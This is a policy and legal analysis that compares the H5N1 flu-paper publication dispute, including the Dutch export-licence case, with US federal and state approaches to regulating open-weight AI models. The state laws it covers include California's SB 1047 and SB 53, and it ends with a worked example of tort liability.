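The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had paid for both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises it on research others could misuse, whether the journals should publish the papers.

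The board had no power over the journals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it recommended that they publish the papers without some details of the methods, and the US health department agreed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research. Authorised researchers would still get the full details under the plan, according to the timeline in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

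Nobody had a system for deciding who those researchers were or for sending them the details, and the editor of *Science* later gave this as his reason for publishing in full. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes a warning from the head of the National Institutes of Health that withholding details might also endanger a 2011 agreement on sharing flu samples. Developing countries supplied many of the samples and expected to benefit from the research. In February 2012 a meeting organised by the World Health Organization recommended full publication.

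The board reviewed revised manuscripts in March 2012 and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. The majority said new evidence showed how knowing the mutations could improve disease surveillance. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could soon help someone cause harm, and that surveillance was too weak for anyone to use the information in time.

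Both sides relied on expert judgement, since nobody had figures for the chance of an attack or the number of lives publication might save. They also disagreed about marginal risk. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that people with bad intentions did not need their paper because others had already published the methods. Enemark replies that a paper gathering scattered information into one clear account can still make misuse easier.

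Since 2012 the American government has mostly tried to act earlier, when it decides what research to fund. Epstein traces a series of policies, ending with one in 2024, that require extra review before agencies pay for experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. These policies do not cover privately funded work.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law that let them do it directly. *Gain of Function Debate*, slides from an August 2015 meeting in Geneva, says the government thought an export licence was its only instrument. The virus was on the EU's list of dual-use items, and EU rules on exporting those items also covered technical information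 sent abroad. *Science* is an American journal, so the government decided that submitting the paper was an export. It was the first time any European government had demanded a licence for a scientific paper. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he sent the paper without a licence.

The Dutch government held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts from several countries. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, and the minister granted it on 27 April 2012. The minister said he had considered health, safety and the freedom to publish, along with the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

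Fouchier's hospital, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. It argued that the paper fell under two exemptions, for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. In September 2013 a district court rejected both arguments. It said judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of weapons. The court reasoned that the findings were not already public, since *Science* would have been unlikely to want them if they had been. It also held that the research was not basic, because the team had a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need a permit in future. In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, saying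 that Fouchier had received his licence and so had nothing left to sue over. It did not decide whether the exemptions applied, but the Dutch government regarded the outcome as support for its approach.

The flu dispute is a useful test of the theories because neither government had a commercial interest in the papers. Vogel's theory is half right. The European government, not the American one, made it a crime to publish without permission, but it then gave permission, and Enemark thinks a strictly precautionary government would probably have refused. Kagan's prediction seems to fail, because the Dutch dispute went to court and the American one did not. But the American board had only given advice, so there was no order to challenge. The Dutch courts also deferred to officials more than the judges in Bernstein's case did.

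The Dutch minister cited the American board, although Jasanoff's theory predicts that officials in different countries will accept different kinds of evidence. The two governments reached the same result from much the same expert opinions, and differed mainly in the legal tools they had. Her theory fits Germany better, because recognised institutions took responsibility there. The national ethics council issued an opinion in 2014. *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research* describes how the main research funder and the national academy of sciences then set up a joint committee to advise universities on risky work.

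### What carries over to model weights

The legal category officials chose for a publication largely determined which questions they asked about it. When officials treated encryption as a munition, they asked who might receive it. When judges treated source code as speech, they asked whether officials had too much discretion. The Dutch government treated a scientific paper as an export, so national borders mattered even though a journal has readers everywhere. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) points out that it was unclear whether Fouchier would have needed a licence for a journal based in Europe, a question that had little to do with how dangerous the information was. Open-weight models raise the same classification problem, and American courts have not yet settled whether weights are protected speech.

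Exemptions for published material have survived well, but they can be read in two ways. Under the American reasoning of 2011, a program is exempt once its author has published it. Under the Dutch district court's reasoning, information is exempt only if it was public before the author sent it to a journal. Applied to weights, the American version would let any developer release a new model, while the Dutch version would cover only copies of models that people already had. The wording of the exemption will therefore matter for China's draft export controls of 2026, which exempt technology that is already public.

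Controls on encryption were easier to evade when other countries did not share them, but some groups evaded them more easily than others. Volunteers and book publishers found ways around the American rules, while companies that wanted to sell products openly had to obey them, and many exported versions with short keys. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. The January 2000 rule let companies upgrade such products. Developers of frontier models resemble these companies more than Zimmermann, because they are large, easy to find and dependent on expensive hardware. A government could probably enforce a licence requirement against them, but not against their foreign rivals.

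The comparison with weights fails in several ways. Source code explains a method to people who can read it, and a competent programmer can then write the program again. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way or cheaply rebuild them from a description. In this respect weights are more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit declined to give an opinion. Printing the weights in a book would not work either. Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four pages, while Kimi K3's weights would fill 560 million pages at one character per weight and 5,000 characters to a page.

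A flu paper also provides only instructions. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the use of such knowledge depends heavily on how a laboratory is organised and managed, which a paper cannot pass on. Model weights, by contrast, are a finished tool. Someone using a model for help with biology would still need a laboratory, but someone using one that can write working cyberattacks needs little more than a computer. The flu case is therefore more reassuring about biological misuse than about hacking.

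The Dutch government thought it could only refuse a licence or allow full publication. Enemark proposes a third choice, a permit to send the findings to a list of named recipients. AI developers already have a similar option, since they can keep a model closed and sell access to it. This makes it easier to justify restricting the release of weights, because honest users would lose less than the flu researchers would have. They would still depend on the provider, however.

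## The United States: federal decisions on open models

Since 2000, US export rules have mostly not restricted published software, and the federal government has so far treated published model weights the same way. Between 2023 and 2026, two administrations with very different views of AI required developers to report large training runs, tried to require licenses for exporting closed models, and asked companies to submit models for testing, but neither stopped anyone from publishing weights.

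### Monitoring and a short-lived export rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the weights from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. The same rules applied to open and closed models, and no company needed permission to go ahead.

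The order also told the Commerce Department to study models with public weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for comments in early 2024, and some of the replies were as much about the constitution as about risk. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the distinction between open and closed models is somewhat arbitrary, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the government's power to stop people publishing models. The NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence about marginal risk and to be ready to act if the risk grew. A precautionary regulator might have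 responded to the same uncertainty by restricting the largest models until it knew more.

In January 2025, in Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the diffusion of AI. Most of it concerned sales of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It exempted published weights because officials judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the government cannot effectively restrict the spread of advanced capabilities once developers release weights publicly. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model that took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That was below the threshold, and the exemption would have covered the model even above it. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than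 the best open one, since licensing it would have achieved little. Each new best open model would therefore have raised the level at which controls on closed models began.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which it said would burden American companies and harm relations with countries in the rule's second tier. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly backed open models, arguing that startups could use them without depending on a provider and that they had geostrategic value because they might become global standards in business and research. The NTIA had treated open weights as a risk to monitor, whereas the plan presented them as a way to compete, but both policies let developers decide whether to release their models openly.

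### The June 2026 order and the Anthropic models

In spring 2026 models such as Anthropic's Mythos exposed alarming cybersecurity weaknesses, and the White House prepared an order on testing such models before release. Axios reports in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* that Trump cancelled a strict version in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the cancelled draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, while the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Some in industry had wanted 14. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence with the president, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory.

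The signed text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose the trusted partners who get access next. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, pushed for a clause under which nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

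The clause prevents officials from using that section of the order as a basis for licensing, but another clause expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The administration used such powers later the same month, when it issued an export control order on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Granados Hernández and Hoerr, writing for the think tank CEPA in 2026, describe how the administration barred American allies from both models and then reversed itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, reported that more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos while the public still waited for Fable 5. He called the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". The arrangement worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and could cut off access when the government told it to.

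### The argument over Kimi K3

On 16 July Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models and, according to CEPA, cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration had signalled the day before that it might act. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) quoted a senior official who mentioned plenty of ongoing work on concerns about China.

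Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was among the officials who wanted restrictions. He alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained K3 on the output of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation, and had used Nvidia chips that American rules barred from export. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions for distillation that amounted to theft. Others worried about security, since nobody can recall an open model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists among the administration's options a trade blacklist, an official warning against Chinese models, and a plan from 2025 that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

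At first the two leading closed developers seemed to agree with the worried officials. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both favoured more scrutiny of open weights. Sacks replied that this could lead to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors.

Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others urged Washington not to restrict open models, in a letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, and the list eventually grew to more than 200 organisations. The signatories made the usual arguments about competition and customers' control of their data. They conceded that open weights carry real risks, but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders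 need comparable models. Nearly 200 startups told the administration in a separate letter that small developers could not afford the leading closed models. One founder predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business.

Anthropic did not sign. In a post on its website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever wanting to ban open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought a ban on American companies using Chinese models would be useless against misuse, since attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours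 defenders. In biology, he argued, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions and accepted that testing would have to include China to be effective.

If a closed model fails a compulsory test, its developer can add filters and monitoring and then release it. Anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights, so a developer whose open model fails would probably have to keep it closed. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article in the legal magazine Lawfare, drew the same conclusion about a 2024 California bill, which required dangerous models to have precautions that an open release probably could not provide. Amodei's proposal would therefore work much like a licence for the most capable open models, although he does not call it one. His critics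 also objected that Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, would lose nothing and might gain customers. This commercial interest is a good reason to check his argument, but the objection does not address his point about biology.

### The August exemption

On 4 August officials privately described the finished testing framework to AI companies. It covers only closed models, and Axios reported that, under its text, it cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after release. The White House did not intend to publish it.

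Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that open models were exempted from the voluntary safety review partly because a review achieves little if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. It also suggests that the exemption might encourage American companies to build more open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source models. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because testers can examine a model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. A better reason came from Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, who told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want the American government's goodwill, so it could never have reached Moonshot or Alibaba.

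Critics called the exemption a gap. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same models, and thought the administration feared a closed domestic oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, said the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost the administration probably did not want.

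The gap also concerns the ability that the framework measures. In July another Lawfare article warned that open models would soon be capable of the kind of hacking that OpenAI's models had just carried out against Hugging Face. By November anyone could download K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that Britain's AISI found comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in offensive cyber skills. American officials had cut off foreign access to a Mythos model in June, but they had no way to withdraw K3.1 Pro.

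Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might later end the exemption for open models. The programme's secrecy drew complaints from both parties. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might classify the test itself but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, and called the framework a de facto licensing system.

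### Disclosure instead of a ban

On 20 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

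Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Those who favour a tougher line fear that China is using cheap open models to make American companies dependent on them. Two Republican House committee chairmen had already questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which built a coding model on a version of Kimi. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, welcomed the plan and said risks remain even when companies run the models on their own computers. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American providers that keep its data separate. The government had also used Qwen on a website for searching proposed federal regulations.

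A disclosure rule would give customers some information about data handling and dependence, but it would do nothing about dangerous capabilities, since criminals would not disclose which models they use. Companies might also challenge it in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and a federal rule would raise the same question.

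### Whether weights are speech

A licensing requirement for releasing model weights in the United States would likely face a lawsuit from a developer arguing that weights are speech. The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein's successful challenge to the encryption rules. The court later withdrew its opinion, which therefore has no legal force but still influences judges. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the ruling showed code can be speech but left open which code qualifies. He thinks weights do not, because people mainly use them to tell a machine what to do and rarely to explain ideas to each other.

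Rozenshtein borrows an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, every object would be speech, because every object conveys information about itself. Mark and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, which people write, read and teach, but probably not the weights.

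In another Lawfare article, Paradis (2024) argues that language models are a special case because they model expressive activity. On this view, there is a strong argument that a model is pure speech, whether or not anyone can read its weights, and courts should apply their strictest test to rules about it. In a comment to the NTIA, a group led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organization, warned that export controls on weights could unconstitutionally hinder scientific discussion.

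A more promising argument may rest on the rights of users. Rozenshtein accepts that people might have a right to use language models, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game, but he thinks a closed or hosted model satisfies that right. Many organisations want open weights because they do not want a provider to see their data or cut them off, so a court would have to decide whether a hosted model is a fair substitute. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that in a 2024 case about social media almost every justice doubted that using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least in that context.

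### What a licensing scheme would have to survive

The answer to the speech question would determine how much the government has to prove. The table summarises the main possibilities, most of them from Mark and Scher.

| How a court sees the rule | What the government needs |
|---|---|
| An outright ban on publishing protected speech, such as a research paper | Proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
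| A restriction that depends on what the model might tell its users | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule (strict scrutiny) |
| A licence for protected speech | Clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court, and the burden of justifying each refusal |
| A rule about what software does, whatever it expresses | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it (intermediate scrutiny) |
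| A rule about something that is not speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable means |

The first test is extremely hard to meet. A judge applied it in the government's favour in 1979 and stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what was supposedly the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on it. A court order against releasing a model would become pointless in the same way as soon as somebody posted a copy.

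Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a licence. They note that judges have upheld several restrictions that target what software does, including restrictions on programs that copy protected DVDs. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher would rely on the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on a law against helping terrorist groups. The Court let the government bar a charity from teaching such groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could cover a model that helps people make biological weapons, because the harm can lie in the future. They are less confident that it would cover the risk of people losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

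The encryption rules of the 1990s failed in Bernstein's case because they lacked safeguards such as clear standards and court review. The current framework would have a similar problem if Congress made it compulsory without changing it, since developers cannot comply with standards they are not allowed to see. An American open model that had to wait for a 90-day review, the length in the cancelled draft, could also fall another three months behind the closed models it competes with.

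Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building these protections into any licensing system even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The protections would place little burden on the government if courts decided that weights are not protected.

A president probably could not create a licensing system alone. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would need a new statute, and worry that ordinary rule-making would be too slow for AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also thinks recent rulings leave only a narrow path for federal regulation of open models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*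 (2026) lists one bill that would require testing of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft that covers transparency and security testing.

### Distrust of licensing, or rivalry with China

Federal policy on published model weights barely changed after a new administration took office, or after China overtook the United States in open models. Officials exempted published weights from restrictions in January 2025, when Meta's Llama models were among the strongest, and again in August 2026, when the leading open models were Chinese. If rivalry alone had guided the government, it might have tightened its rules once China took the lead. The continued exemption suggests a lasting reluctance to require permission before publication. However, it also benefits the many American companies that now build on open models, and they lobbied hard to keep it.

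Fear of China explains why open models matter so much in Washington, but it does not predict what the government will do, because people who share that fear favour different policies. Kratsios and Bessent cite China as a reason to punish Chinese developers, while the AI Action Plan cites global competition as a reason to promote open models. An article in Just Security, a magazine on law and national security, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, and that the United States should try to remain the central platform on which others build. Dean Ball, who drafted the Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, favours official guidance that would make Chinese open models legally riskier to use.

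Kagan's theory that Americans make policy through lawsuits fits only moderately well here. No court has decided a case about model weights, and the framework came out of private talks between the White House and a few companies, a process his theory would lead one to expect from ministries in other countries. Litigation still influences policy in advance, since lawyers design licensing schemes expecting a lawsuit. Jasanoff's account of American public reasoning fits better. Sacks accused safety advocates of serving large companies, Amodei had to deny that he was protecting his business, and critics from left and right demanded to see the rules. The framework's secrecy is unusual for a country whose expert bodies usually work in public, but she would expect the reaction to it.

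The American approach combines product and process rules, so her distinction does not cleanly separate it from the European one. The NSA's test is a product rule because it depends on how well a model can hack. The exemption is a process rule because it depends only on whether the developer publishes the weights.

The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence that American distrust of prior approval has limits. The administration had just disclaimed compulsory licensing, yet within weeks it became alarmed and restricted two American models. It could do so because one company under American law controlled both. It has no such control over Moonshot, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls still work after publication only if they target the right chokepoints. The United States may therefore tolerate open weights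 partly because it lacks the means to stop them. An American company preparing to publish a model as capable as Mythos would test this, because the government could intervene before the upload and would have to choose between its dislike of licences and its fear of the model. The government has not yet faced that choice, because the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, still trails the best closed ones.

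## American state law: liability and duties for developers who release weights

Federal officials have left developers free to publish weights, but several states have imposed duties on those developers. The most ambitious bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to try to prevent mass harm, including harm that a stranger caused with a downloaded copy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Anyone who wants compensation for injury or damage still has to sue under ordinary tort law.

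### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The final text would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but not the cost threshold, starting in 2027. Under the initial thresholds, the bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B.

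Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

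The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

The duty of care was harder for open developers to meet. The bill required a developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company planning to publish weights would therefore have had to consider what its model could do without its refusals and, if the model was dangerous, to keep it closed or make it less capable.

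The bill also assigned responsibility for modified models. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model and took on the duties. Smaller modifications generally left responsibility with the original developer. However, the final wording also included the $10 million figure in the definition of a derivative, so the original developer might have argued that a copy someone else had fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was not a derivative. The bill voided any licence or other contract term that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access.

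California's Attorney General could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, or 30% for later violations. For a model with a training compute cost of $150 million, the first penalty could have reached $15 million.

### The amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 after objections from companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments added the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, which no agency could lower. They also required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. A company that took sensible precautions would therefore have complied even if its model later caused a disaster. The amendments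 also removed model deletion from the bill's list of remedies a court could order.

Another amendment concerned third parties who modify a model. Calvin wrote that the bill kept the ordinary tort rule that the original developer is not responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped.

After the changes, SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported complaints that the bill would still hold back startups and open-source projects. Others thought it already gave open developers too much. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, had criticized an earlier round of changes, pointing out that developers can easily add precautions that users can trivially undo.

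Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention open models. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. In Jasanoff's terms, he rejected a process rule and asked for something closer to a product rule.

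Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any rule to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems were developing. This resembles the demand for evidence that Vogel sees in American regulation since 1990. Commercial interest is another possible explanation, since he began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

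### Published plans instead of liability

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Like the vetoed bill, it covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

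New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. She signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first state law to require independent safety audits. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its requirements for plans and audits until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, judges in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have effectively set a national standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere.

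| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Independent audit | Every year | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
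| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws apply to open releases because they define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing weights. A large company must therefore publish its risk assessments by the time it uploads a model. Amazon, which published Ergo, easily meets the revenue test, so whether Ergo is covered depends on how much computing it took to train. A smaller company whose model exceeds the compute threshold must still publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and report serious incidents. But the penalties in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers.

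None of these duties remains useful after the upload. The security rules cover "unreleased" weights. Developers must report an incident once they discover it or have good reason to believe it happened, but the publisher of open weights may never learn what users did. When Hochul signed the original act, she wrote in a memo that a developer reporting an incident with a model someone else had modified could describe the limits of its knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reprints the memo. The reporting section in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include this allowance.

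The Illinois audits are also limited. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own plan, and the company publishes a summary. The auditor does not approve releases, and a company whose plan permits open release of a risky model could pass the audit.

The laws address marginal risk. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss dangerous advice from its model because a rival's open model gives the same advice. This is stricter than the comparison OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

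The federal government may challenge these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to oppose state AI rules they consider burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected arguments that the states were compelling companies to speak and interfering with interstate commerce. Such lawsuits would be expected under Kagan's theory of adversarial legalism.

### How tort law would treat a developer

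None of the three state laws gives victims a new right to sue. The New York act expressly preserves duties under other laws, but it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. Victims would have to rely mainly on two older legal theories.

The first is negligence. California requires everyone to take ordinary care to avoid injuring others, a rule the state Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law when it considered SB 1047. A victim must show that the developer owed them this duty, failed to meet it, and caused the damage as a result. The developer's published safety plan could be useful evidence. If the developer promised in the plan to test a model after removing its safeguards and did not, a jury might well find the developer careless.

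The second is product liability, under which a victim who shows that a product was defective can sometimes win without proving carelessness. A court would first have to decide whether weights are a product, and American courts have traditionally applied this law to physical goods. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit heard a case brought by readers who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and been poisoned. It held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software might be one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed, but only as far as it concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The EU's new product liability rules, by contrast, explicitly cover software. Freely released weights are a harder case than a paid app, because no sale takes place and users may change the file before anyone gets hurt.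 Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that someone substantially altered the product.

Both theories are harder to apply when a third party commits the crime, because a court may treat a deliberate crime as an intervening cause that relieves the original wrongdoer of responsibility. But the crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that published a strong hacking model after its own tests had shown that users could easily remove the safeguards would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen hacking. It would have a much better defence if its test results had been reassuring.

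### An attack that causes $500 million of damage

Suppose a Californian company spends $150 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights. A hobbyist spends $5,000 fine-tuning the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uploads the new version to a model-sharing site. A criminal gang abroad downloads it, uses it to write malicious code, then shuts down an electricity company's network and destroys equipment, causing $500 million of damage but no deaths.

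| Who could be sued | Theory | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The gang | Intentional wrongdoing | Victims may not be able to identify its members, reach them abroad or collect any money |
| The hobbyist | Negligence in removing the safeguards and sharing the result | Has little money; the gang's crime came in between |
| The sharing site | Negligence in hosting the modified model | Federal law protects websites from many claims over what users post, and it is unclear whether this covers weights |
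| The original developer | Negligence in releasing the model, or a defective design | The hobbyist's changes and the gang's crime came in between; weights may not be a product |
| The electricity company | Negligence towards its customers, through poor security | Customers who lost only income may have no claim |

The original developer is probably the only defendant that could pay a large part of the damages and that a Californian court could easily reach. The electricity company would sue it for the destroyed equipment. Customers whose shops had to close would have a weaker case, because courts usually do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a large gas leak near Los Angeles. The developer could also argue that the electricity company should receive less compensation because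 its own security was poor.

The hardest part may be proving that the model made a difference. Suppose the gang could have downloaded a rival open model that was almost as good at hacking. The developer would argue that the attack would have happened anyway, so its model was not the cause. This is the same dispute as the one over marginal risk, except that a jury would choose the baseline. The defense creates a perverse incentive, because each developer is safer from lawsuits when others have already released similar models.

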